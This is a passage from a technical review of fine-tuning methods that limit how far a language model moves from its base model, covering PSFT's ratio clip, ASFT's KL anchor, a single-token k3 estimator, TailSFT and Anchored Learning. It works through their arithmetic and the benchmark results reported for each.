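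When Zhu and colleagues used PSFT to train on long worked solutions in mathematics, clipping concentrated on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark pauses, checks and changes of approach. These words' share of the clipping grew as training went on. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns the pattern of long reasoning gradually, with little disturbance to its other abilities.

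These words may stand out for the simpler reason that they recur throughout such solutions, so steps on the early mini-batches have already raised their probability by the time the later ones come up. A drug name that occurs in one example out of 256 gets little of this earlier increase and should seldom reach the limit. If this is right, PSFT slows the learning of shared habits of style more than the learning of isolated facts, unlike DFT, which is slow to learn improbable facts. The published experiments don't test this.

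Zhu and colleagues ran a related test, in which PSFT trained only on positions where the model's next-token entropy was high. On AIME-24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition, with 32 sampled answers per problem, training on all positions gave 26.98 per cent. Training only where entropy exceeded 0.3 gave 25.21, and a threshold of 0.672 gave 24.17. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the scores in the same order were 62.90, 62.48 and 63.71. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on fewer positions may help generalisation, but a gain of 0.8 points on one test is weak evidence for this.

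### Clipping read as an estimate of total variation

There is a more principled defence of PPO's clip, and it is natural to ask whether PSFT can borrow it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, or, put simply, the amount of probability that has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity

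total variation = ½ × average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy

PPO checks whether |r − 1| is within ε for the token sampled from the old policy. This value is a one-sample estimate of the average |r − 1| under that policy.

Qi and colleagues raise this as a criticism, because one sample gives a very noisy estimate when the vocabulary is large. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far beyond any usual limit, though its probability has changed by only about 0.01. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the range for ε = 0.2. In RL the estimate is still right on average, because the samples come from the old policy, which rarely produces the improbable tokens that have extreme ratios.

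In SFT the token comes from the dataset, so the estimate is no longer right even on average. If the example's target token has an old probability of 0.01, the old policy would draw it about once in a hundred tries, but training on the example uses it every time. When the target gains an amount Δ and other tokens only lose, the total variation is Δ, while half of |r − 1| is Δ/(2 · p_old), which is too large when p_old is below 0.5 and too small when it is above. The table shows both quantities for tokens that have just reached PSFT's limit at ε = 0.28.

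| Old probability | Probability at the limit | ½ · \|r − 1\| | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0128 | 0.14 | 0.0028 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The estimate is 50 times too large for the rarest of these tokens. Under the same limit, the probability of the token at 0.75 can change by 75 times as much as that of the token at 0.01.

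The check doesn't detect probability shifts among the other tokens. If the target stays at 0.3 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.5 but the estimate is zero. In RL, the old policy would often have sampled one of those two tokens, and the estimate would then have been nonzero.

PSFT thus keeps the form of PPO's clip without this justification. A cap on relative growth may still be a sensible heuristic, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

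Some RL researchers no longer rely on the ratio. Qi and colleagues base their limit on a direct estimate of how far the distribution has moved. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, call clipping a crude approximation of a KL trust region. During training, at each position where the new distribution is too far from the old one, TROLL replaces it with the closest distribution that satisfies a fixed KL bound. This preserves the gradient at the boundary, where clipping would remove it. On mathematical reasoning, they report success rates roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher than with clipping.

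These results are from RL. The projection needs only the two distributions, regardless of how the token was chosen, so one could apply it to SFT. It would not stop the compounding, because Becker and colleagues also measure distance from the previous policy and do not limit the distance from the original model.

### Removing the clip, and lowering the learning rate

Zhu and colleagues tested PSFT with different values of ε and with no clip. Without the clip, gradient norms were large and unstable, and accuracy on mathematics fluctuated widely. Medium values such as 0.28 gave the best balance of stability and performance.

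The result is weaker evidence about SFT than it appears, because removing the clip from PSFT leaves the factor r in the gradient. A token whose probability has tripled since the policy was last copied gets three times the gradient that SFT would give it, and this factor grows as the probability rises. The ratio therefore contributes to the instability that the clip corrects.

The run without the clip kept higher entropy than the runs with it, so the clip doesn't seem to be what keeps PSFT's entropy up in these experiments. This is also evidence against the usual account of PSFT, in which Zhu and colleagues credit the clip with preventing entropy collapse.

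This ablation also omits the most important result, how well the unclipped model kept its earlier abilities. The nearest evidence comes from robotics. In *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on one new task until each version succeeded in 87 to 95 per cent of attempts. They then tested it on two sets of tasks outside the training. The original model's average success rate on these was 49 per cent, compared with 39 per cent after PPO with a clip at 0.2, 3 per cent after PPO without the clip, and 9 per cent after SFT.

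The difference is striking and isolates the effect of the clip, but it is an RL result on a single new task. PPO also lowers the probability of actions that turned out badly, which SFT never does, and this may have caused some of the damage in the unclipped run. The clip compares the model's probabilities with those of the policy that collected the latest actions, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hard constraint on deviation from the pretrained parameters.

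The difference in learning rates could also explain PSFT's results. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for PSFT and 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times higher, for SFT. PSFT takes eight steps for every SFT step, which only partly offsets this difference. With an optimiser such as Adam, where step size depends mainly on the learning rate, eight PSFT steps in the same direction would cover about 40 per cent of the distance of one SFT step.

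Zhu and colleagues also ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at other learning rates. The table includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output.

| Run | Learning rate | AIME-24 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 11.25 | 73.94 |
| SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.08 | 54.42 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.25 | 68.87 |
| PSFT | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.50 | 71.32 |
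| PSFT | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.38 | 73.03 |

SFT at the higher learning rate lost 19.5 points on IFEval. Cutting the rate to a quarter recovered 14.5 of those points and lowered the AIME-24 score by less than one point. PSFT at 3 × 10⁻⁶ still beat SFT at the lower rate on both tests, by 1.3 points and 2.5 points. PSFT may well add something, but on this model SFT with a lower learning rate achieves most of the instruction-following advantage that PSFT has at the published settings. Zhu and colleagues also find that a higher learning rate makes PSFT clip a larger share of tokens.

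### Starting with a round of ordinary SFT

PSFT can optionally start with a warm-up phase of plain SFT on the same data before clipped training. Zhu and colleagues propose this because the first old policy may be far from the data distribution, which biases an average based on ratios to that policy. The total variation identity partly supports this reasoning, because if the model matched the data distribution exactly, tokens from the dataset would be as good as tokens sampled from the old policy.

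The warm-up improved performance on the target skill. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 19.38 to 22.92 on AIME-24, slightly above SFT, and longer warm-ups helped more. But the warm-up lost the retention that PSFT is meant to provide. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 73.03 without a warm-up to 55.07 with one, compared with 54.42 for SFT alone. The IFEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 69.75 to 33.08, compared with 33.45 for SFT.

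A limit relative to the previous policy could hardly have prevented this, because the clipped phase starts from a model that the unclipped warm-up has already damaged. Nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards its state before the warm-up.

### Measuring from a fixed starting point

Zhu and colleagues update the old policy during training. If they kept it fixed at the initial model, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 would get no gradient once its probability rose above 0.0128.

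Such a copy would put a soft limit on how much probability a target token could gain over the whole of training. It should also make improbable tokens almost impossible to learn, because under PSFT those tokens become likely mainly through repeated refreshes.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule with the same form as PSFT's. In its theoretical version, training on an example answer stops once the answer's probability reaches β times its probability under the fixed initial model. The rule is one-sided, as in PSFT, but it applies to whole answers rather than individual tokens.

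A limit on the probability of a whole answer must be much looser than a limit on a single token. If each token in a 1,000-token answer becomes just 1 per cent more probable, the answer's probability grows about 21,000-fold, so a limit of 1.28 would end training almost at once. The practical algorithm avoids choosing β. It records each answer's loss per token under the initial model, then in every batch skips a set fraction of the answers, those whose loss has fallen the most, and trains on the rest as usual. Training doesn't stall as PSFT would with a fixed copy, because some answers always remain to learn from and a single token's probability can rise by any factor, but for the same reason the rule doesn't limit drift.

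Malladi and colleagues want the model to remain able to produce many different correct answers. They measure this by pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. On the programming test MBPP+, TailSFT raised pass@16 from 74.7 to 78.8 per cent, while the share of individual answers that were correct fell from 53.0 to 51.4 per cent. On four years of AIME problems, pass@16 rose from 15.2 to 18.3 per cent, and on OMEGA-500, another mathematics set, it didn't change.

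Comparing against the starting model helps only when its probabilities indicate which answers have room to improve. In a toy task where every example started with the same room to improve, TailSFT did slightly worse than filters that ignored the starting model and skipped answers with a low loss.

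## Adding a KL anchor to a frozen reference model

A KL anchor adds to the loss a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and a frozen reference model, here the starting model. This penalty grows gradually as the trained model moves away from the reference, and a consistent signal in the data can outweigh it, whereas a clip measured from the same starting model would stop training on improbable tokens almost at once.

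### Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty

The simplest version keeps the usual SFT loss:

loss = −log p + λ · KL

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the anchor, and λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT. The direction of the divergence varies between papers. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) uses KL(model‖reference), while *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses KL(reference‖model).

With KL(reference‖model), adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the target distribution. Ordinary SFT trains the model towards a distribution with all its probability on the target token. The penalised loss instead trains it towards a weighted average of that distribution, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the reference model's distribution, with weight λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.5, the target token's optimal probability is two thirds plus a third of the probability the reference model gave it. This is about 0.67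 whether the reference model gave the token 0.01 or 0.0001. With KL(model‖reference) at the same λ, the optimum would be about 0.45 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. These figures assume that the position has one fixed target and that training can adjust each position independently.

The blend resembles replay, which mixes old training data with the new. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a toy model with two components, one for old behaviour and one for new. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old component to zero, even though the model could represent both. If a fraction of the data is old, the weight of the old component settles at exactly that fraction. The reference model's weight in the blended target, λ/(1 + λ), is analogous to this fraction.

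The anchor only partly resembles replay, because replay brings back old prompts, while the anchor normally compares the two models on the new training text. For example, an anchor computed on mathematics solutions penalises changes in how the model continues those solutions. It affects the model's behaviour on other prompts only through shared parameters.

The results for SFT with a KL penalty are mixed. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a common and robust baseline that prevents forgetting effectively but uses considerable extra memory. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025), a penalty computed at each token position raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 2.71 points over plain SFT, with larger gains for 7-billion-parameter models.

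Zhu and colleagues found no such benefit when they used it, with a coefficient of 0.5, as a baseline for PSFT. The table gives average scores on the mathematics tests and on seven tests of other abilities.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT with KL | 47.08 | 57.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | 36.80 | 50.49 |
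| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT with KL | 34.51 | 49.31 |

The penalty lowered all four averages. On IFEval, SFT had lowered the Qwen model's score by 19.5 points, and the penalty recovered just one point, far less than a lower learning rate did. Computing the anchor only on mathematics text could well explain the small recovery, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The penalty also did little to preserve entropy, which still fell markedly after each epoch. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that a KL constraint slows training and hardly helps to preserve entropy. One possible reason is that the blended target can itself have lower entropy than the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for an entropy of 0.69, and the data contain only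 one of them. The optimum then has an entropy of 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and 0.11 at λ = 0.05.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes the same baseline. On medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4 per cent before training. With 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, SFT with a KL penalty scored 31.0, 31.3 and 31.9 per cent, while plain SFT scored 33.4, 36.0 and 35.7. The penalty thus prevented nearly all of the learning along with any harm. The published settings give a coefficient only for the paper's main method, 0.05. If the baseline used the same value, the result is surprising, because a target token's probability in the blend could still reach 0.95.

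### The ASFT objective

The main method is Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which a different group from PSFT's presented in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* at ICLR 2026. It replaces the SFT loss with the DFT loss:

ASFT loss = −sg(p) log p + λ · KL(base‖model)

The KL term is meant to stop DFT's drift. It uses the base model as the frozen reference and sums over the full vocabulary at each position. The main experiments use λ = 0.05.

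The anchor pushes each token's logit by λ times the token's base probability minus its current probability. It therefore pushes up the logits of tokens that have lost probability since the start of fine-tuning and pushes down those of tokens that have gained. The table shows this push for a target token that the base model gives a probability of 0.3, after updates for other tokens have lowered that probability.

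| Current p | SFT push | DFT push | Anchor push, λ = 0.05 | ASFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

As the token becomes less probable, the anchor's correction grows towards a limit of 0.015, and at p = 0.003 it makes up most of the total correction. That total is still less than a fiftieth of what SFT would apply.

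The anchor also acts on tokens that the example doesn't contain. DFT pushes these tokens down in proportion to their current probability, regardless of their probability under the base model. The anchor pulls each one back toward its base probability. It therefore resists shifts of probability between non-target tokens, which PSFT's clip doesn't detect.

The anchor does not help the model learn unfamiliar tokens. For a target token that starts at probability 0.01, the anchor's push is zero at first. Once the probability reaches 0.02, the anchor pushes back with 0.0005 against DFT's push of 0.0196. ASFT is therefore at least as slow as DFT on tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. Yet ASFT scores far higher than DFT on medical questions, so the gain more plausibly comes from preventing damage than from learning medical terms faster. This fits the earlier suspicion that DFT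 crowds out abilities the model already has.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes the penalty as keeping the model within a trust region. A penalty sets no fixed boundary, but it does imply a limit. DFT has the gradient of −p, so ASFT follows the gradient of the average of −p plus λ times the average KL. The KL starts at zero. If training lowers this combined quantity, then

average KL(base‖model) ≤ (rise in average target probability) / λ

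on the training text. A rise of 0.3 at λ = 0.05 permits an average KL of up to 6 nats, which is very loose, since moving a single token from 0.01 to 0.95 produces a KL of only about 2.9. PSFT's objective offers no comparable guarantee over a long run.

The paper also claims that the anchor preserves the tightness of the lower bound behind DFT. Subtracting a nonnegative penalty keeps the bound valid, but loosens it whenever the penalty is positive. The reason to use the anchor is its effect on drift.

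### The choice of KL direction

ASFT penalises forward KL to encourage mode-covering, which means keeping some probability on every mode (region of high probability) of the base model. According to the paper, reverse KL is mode-seeking and may let the model concentrate on a few likely sequences.

The difference shows up when examples disagree. In the earlier case, 60 per cent of the examples continue with one word and 40 per cent with another. The table shows the probability of the more common word at the optimum of each loss, assuming the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. It includes a variant, discussed below, that adds the ordinary SFT loss as a term.

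| Term added to the DFT loss | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| KL(base‖model) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| KL(model‖base) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SFT loss | 0.91 | 0.85 |

At equal weight, KL(base‖model) keeps far more probability on the less common word than the reverse penalty, KL(model‖base). At a weight of 0.05, the word's probability is 0.11 with the former and 0.02 with the latter. Both penalties prevent complete collapse, and a larger weight on the reverse penalty would narrow the gap.

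At a single position, DFT with the reverse penalty is the standard KL-penalised objective of RL, with a reward of 1 for the target. Its solution multiplies the base model's probability for the target by exp(1/λ) and renormalises. At λ = 0.05 that factor is about 485 million, so the reverse penalty does little to stop the model from moving toward a consistent target.

The paper's ablation compared both KL directions at a range of λ on three medical tests, and forward KL gave consistent improvements. The ablation measured accuracy on the trained subject, so it supports choosing forward KL but doesn't confirm that mode-covering explains the improvements.

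Ordinary SFT minimises a forward KL from the data to the model, and it forgets more than RL, which minimises a reverse KL. Chen and colleagues observe that one would usually expect the opposite, because reverse KL is mode-seeking and so should move probability quickly away from old behaviour. In their simulations with one-dimensional Gaussians, SFT could forget less than RL when the initial policy had a single mode, but RL forgot less when it had several.

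These findings concern the objective that fits the model to new data, and an anchor is a separate term. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* draws this distinction for RL, where the developer adds and tunes the penalty, while the source of the samples determines the direction of the main objective. The effect of a forward KL term also depends on which distribution is on the left of the divergence. Forward KL from the base model encourages the model to keep old behaviour, at least in the contexts where training computes the divergence, but forward KL from new data doesn't, because the new data don't contain that behaviour.

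### The strength of the anchor, and a cheaper substitute

In the sweep over λ, values around 0.1 worked best, twice the 0.05 used in the main experiments. Smaller values anchored the model too weakly, and larger ones restrained it too much. The code documentation for *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT)* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends 0.03 for mixed-precision training, which stores many numbers in 16 bits to save memory. With mixed precision, larger values of λ amplify rounding noise and can destabilise training.

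For one fixed target, the DFT push and the anchor balance when p(1 − p) = λ(p − base probability). The table gives the resulting p, for a sense of the scale.

| λ | Base probability 0.01 | Base probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.52 |

Around the recommended strengths, the anchor barely limits learning of a target that the data support consistently, and it mainly affects tokens that the data support weakly or not at all. At λ = 10, the model could hardly move. It is therefore puzzling that the paper, alongside a comparison of coefficients, describes ASFT's accuracy as superior and stable at every value. If λ covered the same range as the alternative's coefficient, from 0.01 to 10, the highest values should have left the model close to its state before fine-tuning.

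The alternative in that comparison drops the reference model and adds a multiple α of the ordinary SFT loss to the DFT loss:

loss = −(sg(p) + α) log p

This removes the need to run the base model during training. The added term, which the paper calls an anchor, contains no information about the base model and draws the model towards the training data. It keeps the push on improbable targets from vanishing. At p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the push on the logit is 0.059, six times that of DFT. The term also stops the model from dropping a word that appears in some of the examples, as the table for the disagreeing examples shows. It doesn't protect words that only the base model would have used.

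On mathematics, the variant was competitive for α between 0.05 and 0.5, and average accuracy fell from 27.5 to 16.8 per cent as α rose from 0.01 to 10. The accuracies at the two ends are close to those of the parent methods in the paper's main experiments with 10,000 examples, where DFT averaged 27.8 per cent and SFT 16.7. This is expected, since the method is almost pure DFT when α is small and almost pure SFT when it is large.

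On medical questions, accuracy varied erratically between 34.0 and 37.0 per cent as α changed. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of adding knowledge while keeping the model stable, but variation between training runs could also produce a three-point spread. Even the lowest score is slightly above the 33.4 per cent that SFT achieved with 10,000 examples, and well above DFT's 29.2. Adding a small amount of ordinary SFT loss therefore seems to correct much of DFT's weakness on medical questions without a reference model, though the KL anchor scored higher still.

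### Estimating the penalty from one token

The exact KL term needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Many RL programs estimate the divergence from a single token instead. A common choice is an estimator called k3, from a 2020 note by John Schulman:

k3 = ref/p − 1 − log(ref/p)

Here ref is the reference model's probability for the token and p is the current model's. k3 is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the tokens come from the current model, k3 averages to KL(model‖reference). Its gradient, with the sampled tokens held fixed, averages to the gradient of KL(reference‖model), which is the KL direction that ASFT uses.

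Both facts depend on drawing the tokens from the current model, but SFT takes them from a dataset. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ASFT that evaluates k3 only on the target tokens, with a weight K of 0.1. The SFT loss in TorchRL, an RL library for PyTorch, also offers an optional penalty that uses the same formula on the answer tokens of the training data (PyTorch, *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.sft*).

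On target tokens, k3 estimates neither direction of KL, and in combination with DFT it can stop a token from learning. The following calculation is not in Du and colleagues' report. It considers one position with one fixed target, assumes that no other position shares its parameters, starts from p = ref and takes very small steps. The loss is

−sg(p) log p + K(ref/p − 1 − log(ref/p))

and its gradient with respect to log p is

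−p + K(1 − ref/p)

The probability p rises while this gradient is negative. At the start the anchor's part is zero and the gradient is −p, so p begins to rise. As p moves above ref, the anchor's part approaches K, while the DFT part is only p. For an improbable token K is much the larger, so the two soon cancel. Setting the gradient to zero gives

p² − Kp + K · ref = 0

which has two distinct solutions when ref is below K/4. The token stalls at the lower one. With K = 0.1 and ref = 0.01, the solutions are 0.011 and 0.089. The token's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011 and stops, however many times training repeats the example. Between the two solutions the net push is downwards, so the token can escape only if something else lifts it above 0.089.

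The next table compares the final probabilities with those under the exact KL, again for one fixed target.

| Reference probability | k3 on the target, K = 0.1 | Exact KL, λ = 0.1 | Exact KL, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.03 | approaches 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The exact KL has no such trap. The balance condition from the previous subsection rearranges to p² − (1 − λ)p − λ · ref = 0, which has only one positive solution, and p rises to it from any lower starting point. The anchor pushes the target's logit down by λ(p − ref), which is never more than λp. When p is small, the DFT push is about p, which is much larger at λ = 0.05. k3 is computed on target tokens, so it applies its full push every time. If it were computed on tokens drawn from the model, this target would come up only a fraction p of the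 time, and k3's average push would shrink with p too.

The stall also requires DFT's small gradient. With the ordinary SFT loss, the gradient in log p is −1 + K(1 − ref/p), which stays negative for any K up to 1. TorchRL's example uses ordinary SFT with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, so it doesn't stall.

The k3 version has the clear advantage of correcting strongly when a target token has lost probability, because the ratio ref/p is then large. For a target that has fallen from 0.3 to 0.03, the push on its logit at K = 0.1 is 0.90, close to the 0.97 of ordinary SFT, while DFT with the exact KL at the same weight gives 0.056. The correction can become excessive, though. At p = 0.003, the push is about 9.9, ten times the maximum under SFT. The estimator also depends only on the target token, so changes among the other tokens don't affect it if they leave the target's probability unchanged.

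In real training, examples share parameters and the optimiser takes finite steps, so other examples can help a token pass the barrier. Tokens in a phrase that recurs throughout the data would probably pass it, but those in an isolated fact might not. The stall should also matter less when the reference model already assigns high probability to the target tokens. At K = 0.1 it affects only tokens with a reference probability below 0.025, and at K = 0.02 only those below 0.005.

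### Palmyra x6, a large-scale case

Palmyra x6, sold by the company Writer, is a model for multi-step tasks that require software tools. It is the largest documented application of ASFT in this report, with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active per token. Its base is GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference.

Du and colleagues chose the recipe after twelve development runs on a different, less advanced base model. These runs compared plain SFT with ASFT, K = 0.1 with K = 0.02, learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, and several datasets and batch sizes. The final run used K = 0.1, the lower learning rate and a single pass through the data in batches of 16. It also used Muon instead of the Adam optimiser for the large weight matrices. Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update.

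The training data should make stalling less common than it would be with answers written by people. A model attempted each task with an outline of a successful solution in its prompt, and automatic checks kept the attempts that succeeded without copying the outline. A model usually assigns fairly high probability to its own output. But the final run kept the development data and changed the base model, so GLM-5.2 may not have produced the examples it trained on. If training leaves the outline out of the prompt, the least probable tokens may be those the outline prompted, which are part of what the examples are meant to teach.

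Palmyra x6 was also trained very lightly. One development run used a stricter filter that kept 37 per cent of the examples, and another description gives 240 examples for the filtered set. If both refer to the same filter, the full dataset had about 650 examples, enough for about 40 updates. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained on 10,000 medical examples for about 470 updates at a learning rate forty times higher. By this estimate, Palmyra x6's learning rate multiplied by its number of updates was nearly 500 times smaller. The optimisers and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but with so little training a model might stay close to its base without any anchor, and the probability of a very improbable token might not move far enough for the stall to matter.

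Du and colleagues credit the anchor with limiting how far the small dataset can move the model, and also name the low learning rate and the single epoch as safeguards. They publish no scores that separate these influences, and no results comparing plain SFT with ASFT or the two values of K. The development runs paired the weaker anchor with a higher learning rate, so even the unpublished scores from those runs might not isolate the anchor's effect.

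The headline gains, such as 0.32 on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use test scored from zero to one, are relative to Writer's previous default model, so they combine the benefit of starting from GLM-5.2 with whatever the fine-tuning added. A few comparisons with GLM-5.2 itself are relevant to retention. Palmyra x6 scored 80.6 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 81.5 for the base model. FORTRESS pairs each of 500 harmful requests with a similar harmless one. Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 for safety on the harmful requests, against 58.4 for the base model, and 97.4 for helpfulness on the harmless ones, against 97.2. Adding Writer's standard system message raised the safety score to 67.0, an improvement that does not come from the training.

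These scores suggest that the model stayed close to its base on those tests. It may have become slightly less safe, but 500 prompts are too few to establish this firmly. The scores don't show that the anchor kept the model close to its base. Du and colleagues say they have not rigorously verified that the anchor limits changes in refusal behaviour, and a vendor's account of its own product is weak evidence for any stronger claim.

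## Other ways to limit the update: moving targets, weight caps and soft limits on early tokens

PSFT removes a token's gradient at a set limit, and ASFT adds a pull back towards the base model. Other researchers have changed the distribution the model trains towards, capped the weight on improbable tokens, or slowed training on an answer's first few tokens. Slowing training on early tokens is the oldest of these ideas and comes from work on preserving a model's refusals of harmful requests.

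### A target that moves with the model

Anchored Learning, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains twice on the same data. An ordinary SFT run first produces a model that has learned the task but forgotten much else. The method then freezes that model, returns to the base model, and moves it towards the SFT model in rounds.

1. At each position in the training text, mix the current model's next-token distribution with that of the frozen SFT model. The mixture is the anchor.
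2. Hold the anchor fixed and train the current model to match it, by minimising KL(anchor‖model) over several passes through the data. Training one model to match another's distribution in this way is known as distillation.
3. Build a new anchor from the updated model and repeat.

The word "anchor" is confusing here because ASFT's anchor keeps the model near the base. This one moves the model away from the base in stages, and the loss has no term that pulls it back.

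The mixing coefficient α sets how far each anchor lies towards the SFT model. Wang and colleagues give two rules:

probability rule: anchor = (1 − α) · current + α · SFT

logit rule: anchor ∝ current^(1 − α) · SFT^α

The logit rule averages the two models' logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It gives a token little probability if either model gives it a very low probability. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens at a position, and the base model gives the target a probability of 0.01 while the SFT model gives it 0.9. The table shows the target's probability under successive anchors at α = 0.5, assuming the model matches each anchor exactly.

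| Round | Probability rule | Logit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The rules differ most in the first round, and by the third they agree.

Wang and colleagues prove that no anchor is too far from the model it starts from:

probability rule: KL(anchor‖current) ≤ α · KL(SFT‖current)

logit rule: KL(anchor‖current) ≤ α/(1 − α) · KL(current‖SFT)

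The probability bound holds because KL divergence is convex in its first argument. The logit bound holds because the logit anchor is the distribution that minimises (1 − α) times its KL from the current model plus α times its KL from the SFT model. This sum equals α · KL(current‖SFT) at the current model, so it can't be larger at the anchor. Dropping the second term then gives the bound.

These limits are proportional to the remaining distance between the two models, so they are loosest at the start. In the example, the first-round bounds are 1.9 nats for the probability rule and 2.2 nats for the logit rule, while the anchors lie 1.4 and 0.5 nats from the base model. The bounds also apply only to the anchor, not to the model after training, and only on the training text.

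A further result describes where the rounds lead. If the model matches every anchor exactly under the probability rule, then after t rounds

model = (1 − α)^t · base + (1 − (1 − α)^t) · SFT

and its KL divergence from the SFT model shrinks at least as fast as (1 − α)^t. The main experiments use α = 0.5 and five rounds. At those settings the base model's share would be 1/32, or about 3 per cent. (They use the logit rule, but there too exact matching would leave 1/32 of the weight on the base model's logits.)

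A model that is 97 per cent the SFT model should have forgotten nearly as much as the SFT model. If Anchored Learning preserves earlier abilities, it must be because the exact-fit assumption fails somewhere, most likely on text outside the training set. Distillation runs only on the new task's examples, so the loss doesn't require the model to copy the SFT model's behaviour on, say, programming questions.

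The gradient suggests another possible reason. At the start of a round under the probability rule, the push on each token's logit is α times the difference between the SFT model's probability and the current model's. This equals the push from direct distillation from the SFT model, scaled down by α, and it falls below this level only as the model gets close to the anchor. If the model never gets very close, Anchored Learning would behave much like plain distillation with smaller steps. The main comparisons don't include a run that distils directly from the SFT model, so they can't separate the benefit of the moving target from that of distillation.

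### What Anchored Learning learns and what it keeps

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on three tasks: iGSM (synthetic school mathematics problems), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval. They measured retention on six other tests, four of them in programming. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a scale from zero to one. Each "general" column shows the average over the six retention tests after training on the task to its left.

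| Method | iGSM | General | MedCalc | General | IFEval | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.184 | 0.571 | 0.133 | 0.571 | 0.398 | 0.571 |
| SFT | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.574 | 0.026 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| SFT, lower learning rate | 0.930 | 0.496 | 0.544 | 0.478 | 0.449 | 0.554 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.606 | 0.119 | 0.356 | 0.092 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| Anchored Learning | 0.936 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.511 | 0.652 | 0.542 |

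On iGSM and MedCalc, SFT removed almost all of the general ability that the six tests measure, while Anchored Learning kept most of it with slightly lower target accuracy. With a KL penalty, computed as KL(model‖base) with a coefficient of 0.2, the model learned far less than with SFT and still lost most of its general score. Wang and colleagues think the task loss and a fixed penalty conflict throughout training, so they move the target instead.

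The abstract describes these results a little loosely. It cites "75.2%" for iGSM as an example of near-optimal gains, but accuracy rose by 75.2 percentage points, from 18.4 to 93.6 per cent. It also puts the loss in general performance on iGSM and MedCalc at under 5 per cent, but the loss is 3.8 points after iGSM and 6.0 after MedCalc.

A more telling comparison is SFT with a learning rate ten times lower, which on iGSM came within 0.6 points of Anchored Learning on the target and 3.7 points on the general score. Most of the general difference comes from one test, Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a given number. The low-rate model scored 0.004 on Countdown and the anchored model 0.184, while on the other five tests the low-rate model averaged 0.594 and the anchored model 0.603. When asked to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77, the low-rate model wrote out variable definitions in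 the style of the iGSM solutions and ended with an incorrect answer, (55 + 56) × 77. The gap in general score was similar for smaller and larger Qwen models, at 2.1 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4 with 7 billion.

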